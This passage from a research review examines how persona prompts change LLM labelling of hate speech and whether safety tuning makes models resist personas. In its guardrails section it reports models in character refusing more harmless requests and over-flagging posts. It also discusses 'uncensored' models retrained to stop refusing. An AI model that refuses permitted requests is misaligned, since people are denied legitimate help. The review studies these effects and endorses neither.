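Those tests did not include personas defined by race, religion or disability, and models may have learned stronger stereotypes about the abilities of these groups. Yang and colleagues did include race. Qwen3's performance on film reviews fell 9.2% when it was given the persona of a young Black woman, a much larger effect than the gender differences. But this was the worst result among 12 personas, in the least stable of the three models they tested.

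## Do socially sensitive topics add an effect of their own?

The evidence so far neither establishes nor rules out a separate effect of topic sensitivity. Yang and colleagues found larger persona effects on hate speech than on commonsense questions or film reviews, but hate speech is both a charged subject and one people disagree about. They mention the ambiguity of the labels and also the fact that they had designed their personas to bear on social problems. If sensitivity had an effect of its own, a persona would change more answers on a charged topic than on a neutral one even when annotators disagreed equally about both. What a persona implies about the particular post seems to matter more than how sensitive the topic is.

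### Two results that seem to conflict

Beck and colleagues compared 17 models and found that personas changed fewer labels on the two hate speech datasets than on online forum comments rated for toxicity and tweets rated for sentiment. Toxicity is about as sensitive a topic as hate speech, and sentiment is usually much less sensitive, so sensitivity can't explain this ranking. Disagreement among annotators explains it better, as Beck and colleagues also suggest, because annotators agreed least on the forum comments and the sentiment tweets.

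But the two datasets on which labels changed most also left the most room for change. They had five possible labels, while the hate speech datasets had two and four. On a five-point scale, a slight shift can turn "slightly toxic" into "moderately toxic", whereas a yes-or-no label has only one boundary to cross. Two labels drawn at random from a dataset's official labels would differ 72% of the time for the sentiment tweets and 66% for the forum comments, but only 35% and 23% for the hate speech datasets. The datasets also differ in text length and in who annotated them, and either difference could affect the comparison.

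The number of labels doesn't explain Yang and colleagues' result, because their commonsense questions had five possible answers and their hate speech posts had only three. They also calculated alpha differently for hate speech alone, counting a disagreement between neighbouring labels, such as "normal" and "offensive", as less serious than one between the extremes. This probably made the personas look more alike on hate speech, so the real difference between the tasks may be larger.

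The two studies may not conflict, because they measured different things. When personas disagree about a post, the majority vote used by Beck and colleagues can hide the changes, while the agreement measured by Yang and colleagues falls. A divisive topic could therefore produce low agreement between personas but change few predictions.

### Posts with and without a target

Yang and colleagues' hate speech data include some posts that target people by race, religion or gender, though most posts have no target. The personas, labels and instructions are the same for both groups. If sensitivity strengthened the effect of personas, that effect should be largest on the targeted posts.

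The error scores don't show that sensitive topics add an effect of their own. Mistral's best persona for each kind of post reduced its error by 26 points on untargeted posts, 11 on posts about race and 10 on posts about religion. For GPT-OSS, the reductions were 13, 5 and 8 points. Errors on untargeted posts started higher, so they could fall further, but neither model improved clearly more on the posts about race or religion even as a proportion of the starting error.

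This is only a rough test. On targeted posts, a persona might correct some labels and make others wrong, which would leave the overall error unchanged. Untargeted posts can also be sensitive, for example because they are obscene or political.

Human ratings also don't suggest a simple link between how sensitive a topic is and how well raters' personal attributes explain their ratings. In the data that Hu and Collier analysed, personal attributes explained more of the variance in ratings of irony, which is rarely a sensitive topic, than in ratings of social bias.

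### Consistent effects that don't match people's

Two other studies found large persona effects on hateful or toxic posts. Neither included a neutral topic for comparison, but they show what kind of effect personas have on sensitive material.

In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B label 571 posts as toxic or not. To compare persona effects with run-to-run noise, they ran each model under 1,000 different personas and another 1,000 times without one. The personas came from PersonaHub, a large collection of machine-written descriptions, mostly of jobs and interests. Agreement with the human labels varied much more across personas than across the runs without one. When the researchers reran personas with the highest, middling and lowest agreement 30 times each, the order stayed almost the same, so these effects were not noise.

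Persona prompts were less successful at reproducing differences between groups of people. Earlier research had found that conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic, and posts in African-American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Fröhling and colleagues inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into otherwise neutral persona descriptions and asked the models to rate the posts' toxicity from 1 to 5. On anti-Black posts, Qwen's ratings averaged 4.69 with the Black personas and 4.61 with the conservative ones. Mistral's averages were in the opposite order, at 4.51 and 4.58. Of the effects the researchers tested, only Qwen's on anti-Black posts were statistically significant.

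On a few posts, the inserted word made a large difference. Qwen rated a friendly greeting that used a reclaimed racial slur 2.3 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones. The average gap across all the posts in African-American English was 0.04 points, so differences this large must have been rare or have largely cancelled out. All these posts are on sensitive subjects, but most don't change meaning with the speaker's race, as the slur does.

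Yuan, Nie and colleagues tested personality instead of demographics in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025). Their 16 personas came from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire of limited scientific validity that classifies people on four scales, such as Thinking or Feeling and Sensing or Intuition. In a survey of 293 university students and staff, Feeling types tended to label more tweets as hate speech than Thinking types did. The figures for single types are rough, though, because each type had about 18 people on average.

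Yuan and colleagues then gave the personas to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models always chose the most probable answer, so their answers did not vary between runs. On about 20,600 tweets that human annotators had labelled hateful or offensive, one pair of Qwen2.5-7B's personas disagreed on only 8% of labels, while another pair disagreed on 63%. The second pair differed on only one of the four scales, Sensing versus Intuition.

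One of the two personas behind the 63% labelled every tweet as hate speech, so the other must have labelled 37% of them that way. The first persona did not distinguish between tweets at all, which no group of people in the survey came close to doing, so the 63% does not necessarily reflect a profound difference of opinion.

All four models gave the answer "yes, this is hate speech" a higher raw score with Thinking personas than with Feeling personas, the reverse of the human pattern. The label also depends on the score for "no", which may rise too, so it is unclear how many labels this changed.

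One of Yuan and colleagues' datasets contained only posts that annotators from five countries had all classified as hateful, so it was sensitive but not very disputed. Personas still changed how models labelled these posts. Falcon3-Mamba-7B, for example, typically missed between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the persona. A persona can therefore change labels even when people agree on them, but sensitivity was not necessarily the cause. A model that misses a third of clearly hateful posts is probably unsure about many of them, and uncertain labels are easier to change on any topic.

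### Why politics stands out

The persona's attribute matters as well as the topic. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, political personas agreed with each other least in all three models, though education was equally low in Qwen3. An older study found something similar for one model, but only on one of two measures. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, asked GPT-3.5 to suppose that it was a person with a given attribute and to say whether each of 500 posts was hateful. For each attribute, the table gives the lowest and highest share of posts that the model flagged, and its lowest and highest agreement with the majority of human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa:

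| Attribute (number of personas) | Posts flagged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (3) | 46–58% | 0.52–0.57 |
| Ethnicity (5) | 56–64% | 0.49–0.52 |
| Politics (3) | 47–53% | 0.48–0.61 |
| Religion (6) | 43–55% | 0.51–0.54 |
| Education (6) | 44–50% | 0.48–0.53 |

Gender and religion changed the number of flagged posts most, while politics had the largest effect on agreement with people. Agreement was 0.61 with the liberal persona, 0.48 with the conservative one and about 0.52 without a persona. Since the liberal persona flagged only six percentage points more posts than the conservative one, it probably also flagged a somewhat different set of posts. Politics had little effect on the second model, FlanT5-XXL, whose agreement with people varied by only 0.01 and whose share of flagged posts varied by three points.

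Politics probably has an influence because a political label describes a person's opinions, while age and level of education are only loosely related to them. What counts as hate speech is also politically disputed, so "left-wing" gives a model a fairly direct hint about how to answer. For example, with the left-wing persona, GPT-OSS labelled the post on white South Africans in their swimming costumes offensive, and its reasoning included the line "Left-wing perspective likely sensitive to racism and stereotyping". With the right-wing persona, it classed the post as mild teasing and labelled it normal. This is a single case, which Yang and colleagues chose because the contrast was stark.

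If this explanation is right, political personas should have much less influence on a sensitive question that doesn't divide people along party lines. Other attributes are also sometimes more influential than politics. For the posts that Beck and colleagues took from the social network Gab, race had an especially strong effect in several model families.

Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, asked models to judge tweets about the 2020 American elections from far-right, conservative, centrist and progressive viewpoints. Larger models with explicit reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, distinguished between the viewpoints more consistently, while smaller models often missed the differences. A small model's weak response to political personas may therefore reflect its limited ability rather than the political topic.

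### Do left and right move labels equally far?

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six open models take the Political Compass Test under 200,000 personas from PersonaHub. The test has 62 questions and places a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. Each model's position varied widely with the persona. For each model, the researchers then selected 100 personas from each corner of the compass and had the model label posts or memes as hateful or not under each persona.

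The labels changed far less than the wide spread of political answers might suggest. Accuracy on written posts rose by about one percentage point at most. The table gives the share of 10,000 posts that each of the three text models flagged:

| Model | No persona (estimated) | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
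| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

The estimates in the first column follow from the accuracy and macro-F1 scores that Civelli and colleagues report for the models without a persona. If s is the share of posts that are officially hateful plus the share that the model flags, then:

macro-F1 = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (s(2 − s))

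The published precision and recall imply that about 22% of the posts were officially labeled hateful, and subtracting this from s gives the share flagged. The same calculation reproduces the published rates for the authoritarian-right personas.

The left and right personas shifted the labels from the baseline by different amounts. The authoritarian-right personas lowered the share of flagged posts by about 6, 4 and 3 percentage points in the three models. The libertarian-left personas lowered it by about 3 points in the smaller Llama model and raised it by about 1 point in the other two.

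However, the average across the four corners was below the baseline in every model, so playing any character may have made the models a little milder. Relative to this average, the authoritarian right and the libertarian left moved the labels about equally far in the smaller Llama model. The authoritarian right moved them slightly further in the larger Llama model, and the libertarian left moved them much further in Qwen. The apparently unequal response to left and right could therefore be a general effect of role-play combined with a political effect that has no consistent tilt. A placebo persona with no political content would help to separate the two effects.

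The choice of reference point also matters in Yang and colleagues' results. Mistral and Qwen3 used the label "hate speech" more with either a left-wing or a right-wing persona than with a centrist one, so both personas shifted the labels in the same direction relative to the centre.

Political effects may also not show up in overall flagging rates. If left-wing personas flag more attacks on the left and fewer on the right, their total may hardly change. Civelli and colleagues also tested the personas on 688 hateful statements about political groups, such as communists and conservatives. The personas tended to defend their own side and play down the harmfulness of attacks on the other. Personas from the same corner of the compass also agreed with each other significantly more than with those from other corners, and this difference was larger in larger models.

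Personas may have less effect when the content includes images. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found that political personas had minimal impact on detecting hateful content that combines images and text, even when the prompt emphasised the political orientation.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Results from Pihulski and Kocoń and from Civelli and colleagues suggest that political personas have larger effects in more capable models. If so, the effects may well be larger in newer models.

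### An experiment to separate the two

None of the studies above varied disagreement and sensitivity independently. An experiment that did so would need four kinds of item, all with the same question and the same possible answers. The question could be whether a message is offensive:

| | Annotators mostly agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive topic** | A notice of a mosque's opening hours; a threat against its worshippers | A joke about priests |
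| **Neutral topic** | A thank-you note to a plumber; a string of insults about a colleague's spreadsheet | A one-word reply to a long apology |

One group of people would rate how offensive each message is, and another would rate how sensitive its topic is. The researchers would then match the four groups of messages for length and for the share that people find offensive. They would also need to match them for each model's confidence in its answers without a persona. Otherwise, personas might have a larger effect on sensitive messages only because those messages are harder for the model.

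Every persona would label every message. If the personas differed only in politics, race and religion, the comparison would be biased toward finding larger persona effects on the sensitive messages, because those attributes have little to do with one-word replies. The personas should therefore also differ in some attributes that might divide people over the neutral messages, such as being a manager or a new employee. The design would also need a placebo persona and repeated runs.

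Suppose personas changed 20% of the labels on messages people disagreed about and 5% on those people agreed on, whether or not the topic was sensitive. Disagreement alone would explain the pattern. If personas instead changed 30% of the labels on disputed sensitive messages and 20% on disputed neutral ones, sensitivity would have an effect of its own, at least where people disagree.

The experiment would need about 900 sensitive messages and 900 neutral ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between change rates of 15% and 20%. That is feasible, since Yuan and colleagues labelled more than 20,000 tweets under 16 personas with each of four models. Collecting enough human ratings to establish which messages people really disagree about would probably be harder.

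## Does safety tuning make a model's reasoning resist personas?

Yang and colleagues suggest that safety tuning might make a model's reasoning resist personas. No persona significantly improved their three models' rationales on hate speech, even when it improved the labels. They infer that, on sensitive topics, safety tuning creates a "rigid reasoning template" that persona prompts can't override. But personas also did little for the rationales on commonsense questions and film reviews, so the researchers add that the rigidity "is not unique to safety" and that models generally resist adapting their reasoning to a persona. The evidence fits this general resistance better than the safety-tuning hypothesis, although none of the studies below isolates the effect of safety tuning.

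A persona could make a model highlight quite different words without bringing them any closer to the annotators' words, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that the model's reasoning is rigid. If safety tuning causes rigidity, a model's reasoning should vary less between personas on sensitive topics than on neutral ones, and models with heavier safety tuning should be more rigid than models with less. Training the same model without the safety data should also let personas change its reasoning more, mainly on sensitive topics.

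### Agreement about the words

Yang and colleagues calculated inter-persona agreement for rationales as well as labels, treating each word of a text as either highlighted or not. For hate speech they give one alpha per attribute, so the table shows the range:

| Task | GPT-OSS | Mistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.71–0.76 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Commonsense | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
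| Film reviews | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The results don't suggest that sensitive topics make reasoning more uniform. If they did, agreement would be highest on hate speech (first row), but in Mistral it is lowest there. In GPT-OSS, agreement on hate speech is about the same as on film reviews and lower than on commonsense questions, and in Qwen3 it lies between the two.

The tasks used different personas, but this probably doesn't explain why the results fail to support the hypothesis. The composite personas on the neutral tasks could differ in three attributes at once, which should lower agreement on those tasks and make the model look more rigid on hate speech by comparison.

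Two other features of the data could hide some rigidity. A persona that labels a post "normal" has less reason to highlight anything in it, so disagreement about labels can lower agreement on rationales. Personas disagreed about labels most on hate speech. Run-to-run noise also limits agreement. Suppose GPT-OSS's rationales on hate speech had an alpha of only 0.75 across two runs with the same persona. An alpha of 0.74 between different ages would then mean that age had almost no effect on which words the model highlighted. The agreement figures are therefore evidence against the hypothesis, but they don't rule it out.

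There is also a simpler reason why different personas might highlight the same words, which is that the text leaves little choice. If a post contains one slur, nearly anyone who has to justify a label will point to it. Mistral's political personas fit this account. Their alpha was only 0.57 for labels but 0.75 for rationales, so they often disagreed about how bad a post was while pointing to much the same words. (The two alphas weight disagreements differently, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

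The text can't be the whole explanation, because people choose different words. On commonsense questions, all three models' rationales without a persona matched those of older white annotators best and those of younger Black annotators worst. The gap was about nine points, though some of it could arise if one annotator highlighted more words than another. Even the best persona for each group improved the match by at most 1.5 points, and in Qwen3 it made the match slightly worse for every group. Commonsense questions are not a sensitive topic, so this is evidence that the models resist personas in general.

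### One post under four personas

The wording of GPT-OSS's reasoning looks more like a template. Yang and colleagues print its reasoning about the post on white South Africans in their swimming costumes under four personas:

| Persona | Main argument | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No formal education | It mocks people for their race, but doesn't call for violence | Offensive |
| Higher education | It demeans a racial group, which many moderation rules treat as hateful | Hate speech |
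| Left-wing | It targets a group by race and may be a microaggression | Offensive |
| Right-wing | It is mild mockery and doesn't incite violence | Normal |

In all four cases the model considered whether the post attacked a group because of its race, and in three it noted that the post contained no violence or incitement. These are the usual questions in a platform's moderation policy. With the higher-education persona, the model mentioned "moderation frameworks" even while speaking in character as someone used to analysing language. Yet the model gave three different labels across the four personas, so considering the same questions didn't always lead it to the same answer.

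The personas seemed to affect the model's reasoning at different points. With the left-wing persona, the model considered what a left-wing person would be sensitive to before it settled on a label. With the uneducated persona, it first weighed the categories in its usual analytical style and leaned towards "offensive", and only then began to write lines such as "I ain't never been to school much". In that case, the persona may have changed little more than how the model expressed a decision it had already made.

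Some of the differences between the four labels may also be noise. Yang and colleagues show repeated runs for another post, which called antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, "the real nazis". With the same uneducated persona, GPT-OSS labelled the post offensive in one run and hate speech in the next. It appealed to policy both times. In the first run, it reasoned that a political ideology isn't a protected class, and in the second, it claimed that many moderation guidelines would count the post as extremist hate speech.

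Mistral and Qwen3 didn't appeal to moderation policies the way GPT-OSS did. Mistral labelled the post normal in all three runs, explaining each time in a plain-spoken voice that there was no cussing or name-calling. Qwen3 reasoned about the persona rather than as the persona, suggesting that a person without schooling might not know what either term meant. A few examples can't show how common these responses are, but they suggest that the policy language is characteristic of GPT-OSS and not of safety-tuned models in general.

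If safety tuning makes a model's reasoning resist personas, GPT-OSS should be the most rigid of the three models. Its labels varied little between personas, but its rationales varied more than Mistral's on every attribute.

Personas changed the style of the written reasoning in every model. Yang and colleagues measured style with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text. Changing the persona from higher education to no formal education raised the score from 28 to 87 in Mistral, from 53 to 65 in GPT-OSS and from 51 to 65 in Qwen3. A template could still affect whether personas also change the standards a model applies when it reasons, which these scores don't measure.

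### Where the policy language could come from

Training on written safety policies could produce this kind of wording. In one version, a developer gives a model rules about harmful content, and the model uses them to reason through example requests. The developer keeps the examples that apply the rules well, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains the model on the edited examples. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning, including phrases such as "protected group", without seeing the rules. If the examples apply the same rules whoever is asking, the model may keep applying them when a prompt assigns it a persona.

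A model can also learn from written principles without ever mentioning them. In constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and compare answers during training, and it can learn to prefer certain answers as a result. Rogers and Zhang (2025) report in *A bias towards neutrality?* that Qwen's developers described this approach as their starting point for safety training. That might be why Qwen3's reasoning about the antifa post contains general definitions of hate speech but no appeals to guidelines, although the developers were describing earlier Qwen models.

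The wording could also come from pre-training. Moderation policies are common on the internet, and the prompt asked for moderation labels without defining them. Even a model without safety tuning might reasonably apply the standards that platforms usually use.

The policy language may also have had no influence on the label, if the model has merely learned that such explanations sound right. Deleting the sentences about policy from the reasoning and letting the model continue would test this. If it usually gives the same label, those sentences probably had little influence. If the labels change and the persona affects them more, the case for a template becomes much stronger.

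### Playing villains

Safety-tuned models should have the most trouble playing personas that conflict with their safety training. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictional characters. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to sort characters from a large collection of scenes into four moral levels. Moral paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but may use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first, and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon, actively try to harm others.

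The test used 200 characters from each level, taken from 325 scenes. The prompt told the model it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue in the character's voice. The 15 models, mostly from 2025, included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.6. Three appear both with and without written reasoning, so the results have 18 entries.

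Language models then scored the performances. They listed every inconsistency with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The final score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the severity ratings, D_m is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer performances, which have more room for mistakes.

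| Level | Average score | Share of the source collection |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

Scores fell at every step, whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, and Qwen3-Max scored lowest, with 2.33.

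Yi and colleagues also calculated an average penalty for each of 77 character traits. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). For a scene in which a manipulative queen confronts a paranoid king, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The researchers conclude that safety tuning suppresses deceit and manipulation because it teaches models to be honest and helpful.

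This reading is plausible, but the scores don't track how much harm a character does. They dropped by 0.43 between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, but by only 0.09 between egoists and villains. Villains differ from egoists mainly in wanting to hurt people, which is what safety tuning most obviously discourages. The shouting match is also odd for a model that avoids harmful content, since it replaced subtle manipulation with threats of violence. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalise deceptive language more than aggression. But scheming may just be harder to write, because a schemer has to hide things from the other characters while the reader follows the plan.

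The traits give some support to this second explanation. "Loyal" had a higher penalty than "cruel" wherever both occurred, and loyal moral paragons (3.43) had a higher penalty than cruel villains (3.33), even though safety tuning gives a model no reason to avoid loyalty. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are villains with nearly identical traits (both are malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative), but Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. These two are among the most extreme cases out of 200, so chance probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, something other than those four traits must have mattered a lot.

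A shortage of good examples is another possible cause, since villains are rare in the source collection. But if models' training data have a similar mix of characters, scarcity can't explain why egoists are so hard to play, because egoists are about ten times as common in the collection as villains and more common than moral paragons.

The scoring method may account for part of the gap. Each turn adds 0.15, so a character who speaks three fewer turns than another scores 0.45 lower for the same errors, about as much as the drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists. The trait penalties offer some evidence of this effect. Across the ten most common traits, the average penalty was about 3.15 for paragons and 3.40 for villains, a gap of roughly 0.25, while their scores differed by 0.59. If the penalties are the points deducted for errors, villains speaking about two fewer turns would explain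 the rest.

Yi and colleagues also don't report checking the scores against human ratings. The models that did the scoring have presumably had safety tuning too, so they may be bad at judging whether a villain is convincing.

### Do safer models make worse villains?

Claude models have a reputation for strong safety tuning, and Yi and colleagues stress that Claude's four entries ranked only 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th of 18 as villains. But a low score for villains doesn't mean much if a model also scores low for heroes. For seven models, the researchers give results for every level with and without written reasoning. The table shows how far each model's score fell between moral paragons and villains:

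| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The Claude models had large drops, but Grok 4 Fast had one just as large. Switching reasoning on or off changed several models' drops by 0.15 or more, so small differences between models may well be noise. The ranking by safety is also based on reputation, and nobody measured how much safety tuning each model had received.

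If safety tuning gave models a fixed template for reasoning about bad behaviour, writing out their reasoning should give that template more influence and make their portrayals of villains worse. Averaged over the seven models, reasoning lowered the score for villains by only 0.02, slightly less than the 0.05 drop for flawed-but-good characters.

Models play bad characters worse than good ones, at least as other models judge it. Safety tuning may be one of the reasons, but the study doesn't compare any model with a version that had less safety tuning. We can also learn little from it about demographic personas, because being 65 or Hindu doesn't conflict with honesty or helpfulness in the way that being a poisoner does.

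### Guardrails and safe answers

Another possible explanation is guardrail sensitivity, which is how readily a model's built-in safety measures, or guardrails, change or block an answer. This explanation concerns the labels more than the reasoning, because a sensitive model might choose whichever label seems safest, whatever the persona.

Rogers and Zhang looked for such an effect in four open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2, Mistral-7b, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7b. In earlier work on more than 170 social groups, Rogers and a colleague gave these models the first words of questions that invite stereotypes, such as "why do older men". Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. Falcon often completed the stereotype and then added a disclaimer.

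The four models then labelled posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Experts had labelled most of the posts pro-Russian, but all four models labelled most of them neutral. Llama-2 chose neutral most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as for refusals.

Two rankings of four models would match by chance only one time in 24. However, Rogers and Zhang stress that the models differed much less in their labels than in their refusals. Falcon rarely refused prompts about stereotypes, but it favored the "neutral" label nearly as much as the others did. The prompt may have contributed to this preference, because it defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. A post that only reported Hungary's refusal to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy fits that definition, though the experts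 classed it as pro-Russian.

Yang and colleagues cite this study when they attribute over-flagging to guardrails. But the errors ran in opposite directions on the two tasks, with Weibo labels too mild and hate speech labels too harsh. Caution could produce both errors if "neutral" is the safe answer about a war and "offensive" is the safe answer about a possible insult. Because this explanation can cover errors in either direction, it needs an independent way to determine which label is safe. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) linked overly harsh labels on implied hate speech to exaggerated safety in three earlier models, including Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

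None of this shows that guardrails resist personas. Rogers and Zhang used only one role, an expert on narratives. Other studies suggest that guardrails respond to identity. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse to argue for a political position if the user seemed likely to disagree with it. Even the user's favorite American football team affected refusals, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it. The persona in that study described the user, not the model, but refusals wouldn't vary this way if the guardrails ignored identity.

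Personas that describe the model have a similar effect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, at the start of a conversation, models playing a character refused more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones than the same models without a character. The extra refusals were mostly of requests for information about public figures or fictional people. As conversations went on, the models' responses to harmful requests became more like those they gave without a persona.

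Guardrails can also interrupt a persona without changing how the model reasons. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, for the role of vulnerable users in emotionally charged conversations, and looked for refusals, disclaimers and referrals to helplines. The paper uses Gemini 2.5 Flash because it stayed in character best, with few such interruptions. Two people judged this informally from short trial conversations, but it points to a problem for comparing models. A model that drops its persona to offer a helpline will look resistant to personas, even if it plays them well the rest of the time.

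### Models with the safety tuning removed

The most informative test would compare two copies of one model whose training differed only in whether it included safety data. If the copy trained without safety data responded more to personas on hate speech but not on film reviews, safety tuning would be the likely cause. If it responded more on both, the safety data would have made the other copy less responsive to personas more generally. The closest available substitutes are "uncensored" models, which are released models retrained, usually by hobbyists or small developers, to stop refusing requests.

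*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how censored and uncensored models labeled hate speech when given political personas. The uncensored models' labels changed more with the persona, as the hypothesis predicts. The censored models were also more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%.

That difference in accuracy makes the result harder to interpret. Models change their labels more easily when they are unsure, so uncensoring might make a model more responsive to personas by making it worse at the task, not by removing a template. Uncensored models may also differ from censored ones in their other training, and a commercial model may have filters unrelated to its tuning.

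Selvaganapathy and Nasim seem to have become more cautious about the cause. In the first version of their paper (2025), they described safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor" that makes models resist personas. In the published version, they say only that higher accuracy is associated with greater resistance, and they attribute the differences to censorship as deployed rather than to safety alignment in isolation. The censored models' accuracy also fell from 78.7% in the first version to 69.0% in the published one, while the uncensored models' accuracy stayed the same, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 5.

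Resistance to personas is a matter of degree, since the political personas that Civelli and colleagues used slightly shifted the labels that ordinary, safety-tuned models assigned.

A second comparison found no such difference. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three small Llama and Gemma models from 2024, along with an uncensored version of each. They tried to give the models a personality by training them on essays by people with known scores on the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and then gave them a personality questionnaire. The uncensored versions did not take on the intended personalities significantly better than the originals.

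This is little evidence against the hypothesis, because the method mostly didn't work. Treating each trait as high or low gives 32 possible profiles, and even the best combination of model and training method reproduced only 3 of them, when guessing would get about 1 right. If both versions of a model are close to guessing, removing the safety tuning can't reveal much. The study also induced personality through training, which may work quite differently from a persona prompt, and a personality questionnaire isn't a very sensitive topic.

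### The assistant's default voice

Chat models may resist personas in general for reasons that aren't specific to safety. Post-training teaches them to answer as a helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, and a short persona description may not be enough to replace that habit.

*Back in Style* (October 2026) tested this by having GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, simulate users with different writing styles. One measure of how well the model kept to each persona's style was a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.18 with a simple description of a type of user, 0.49 with a more detailed definition, and 0.62 when that definition also listed things the persona must and must not do. Without those rules, the model tended to slip back into its assistant voice and make the personas sound alike.

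The researchers call this "de-alignment work", but the result doesn't depend on whether the content is safe. It suggests that a model falls back on its usual manner wherever the persona description leaves something open. "A 65-year-old" leaves almost everything open, including how the person would judge a post or which words would bother them. The rigidity that Yang and colleagues saw on all three tasks may therefore come partly from how little the prompts say about the person.

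## Does post-training in general make models harder to steer?

Any post-training may make a model resist personas, even without safety rules, because it makes some answers more likely at the expense of others. If the training consistently favours one view, the model may become less able to express the opposite view, even on a subject as harmless as how to plan a holiday. Controlled experiments show that this can happen, and comparisons of released models show a milder effect. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and persona prompts may hardly work without that.

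### A strong default is not lost steerability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates two ways a model can become narrower. In default collapse, its answers concentrate on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. In steerability loss, instructions to express another view become less effective. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan has a strong default but is fully steerable.

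A baseline without a persona shows only a model's default behavior. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found a very strong default when they sorted replies to personal problems on Reddit by approach, such as reassuring the person, challenging them or giving practical help. About 46% of the human replies were constructive and reassuring, compared with between 91% and almost 100% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. For the open model Olmo-3-7B, the share was 27% before post-training, 70% after the first stage and 74% at the end. They used a language model to sort the replies, but the share also rose when they used two other models as judges.

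The post-trained Olmo model rarely challenged people constructively, even where the human adviser had. At least one of its six attempts did so in only 7.9% of those cases. When Kumar and colleagues added guidance based on the human reply, the rate rose to about 22%, so the model could challenge people more often than it did by default, but it still usually failed to. They report this test only for the post-trained model, so we can't tell whether post-training had weakened the ability or the model never had much of it.

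### What a reward does to a persona instruction

In a common form of preference learning, training rewards a model for preferred answers and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. If training worked perfectly, the probability of answer y to prompt x would become:

P_trained(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here P_base is the probability in the base model, meaning whichever model this stage of training started from, and r is the reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means stronger pressure from the reward. (Many papers use β for the reciprocal of this quantity, so that a larger β means weaker pressure.)

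Suppose there are two possible answers, one expressing the view that the reward favours and one expressing the opposing view. Without a persona, the base model gives them equal odds. A persona instruction raises the odds of the opposing view to 20 to 1. Now suppose that the reward ignores the instruction and always prefers the favoured view, and that β times the gap in reward is 3. Training divides the odds of the opposing view by exp(3), which is about 20, so even with the instruction they fall to about 1 to 1. The table gives the probability of the opposing view for this gap and for one twice as large:

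| β × reward gap | No instruction | With the persona instruction |
|---|---|---|
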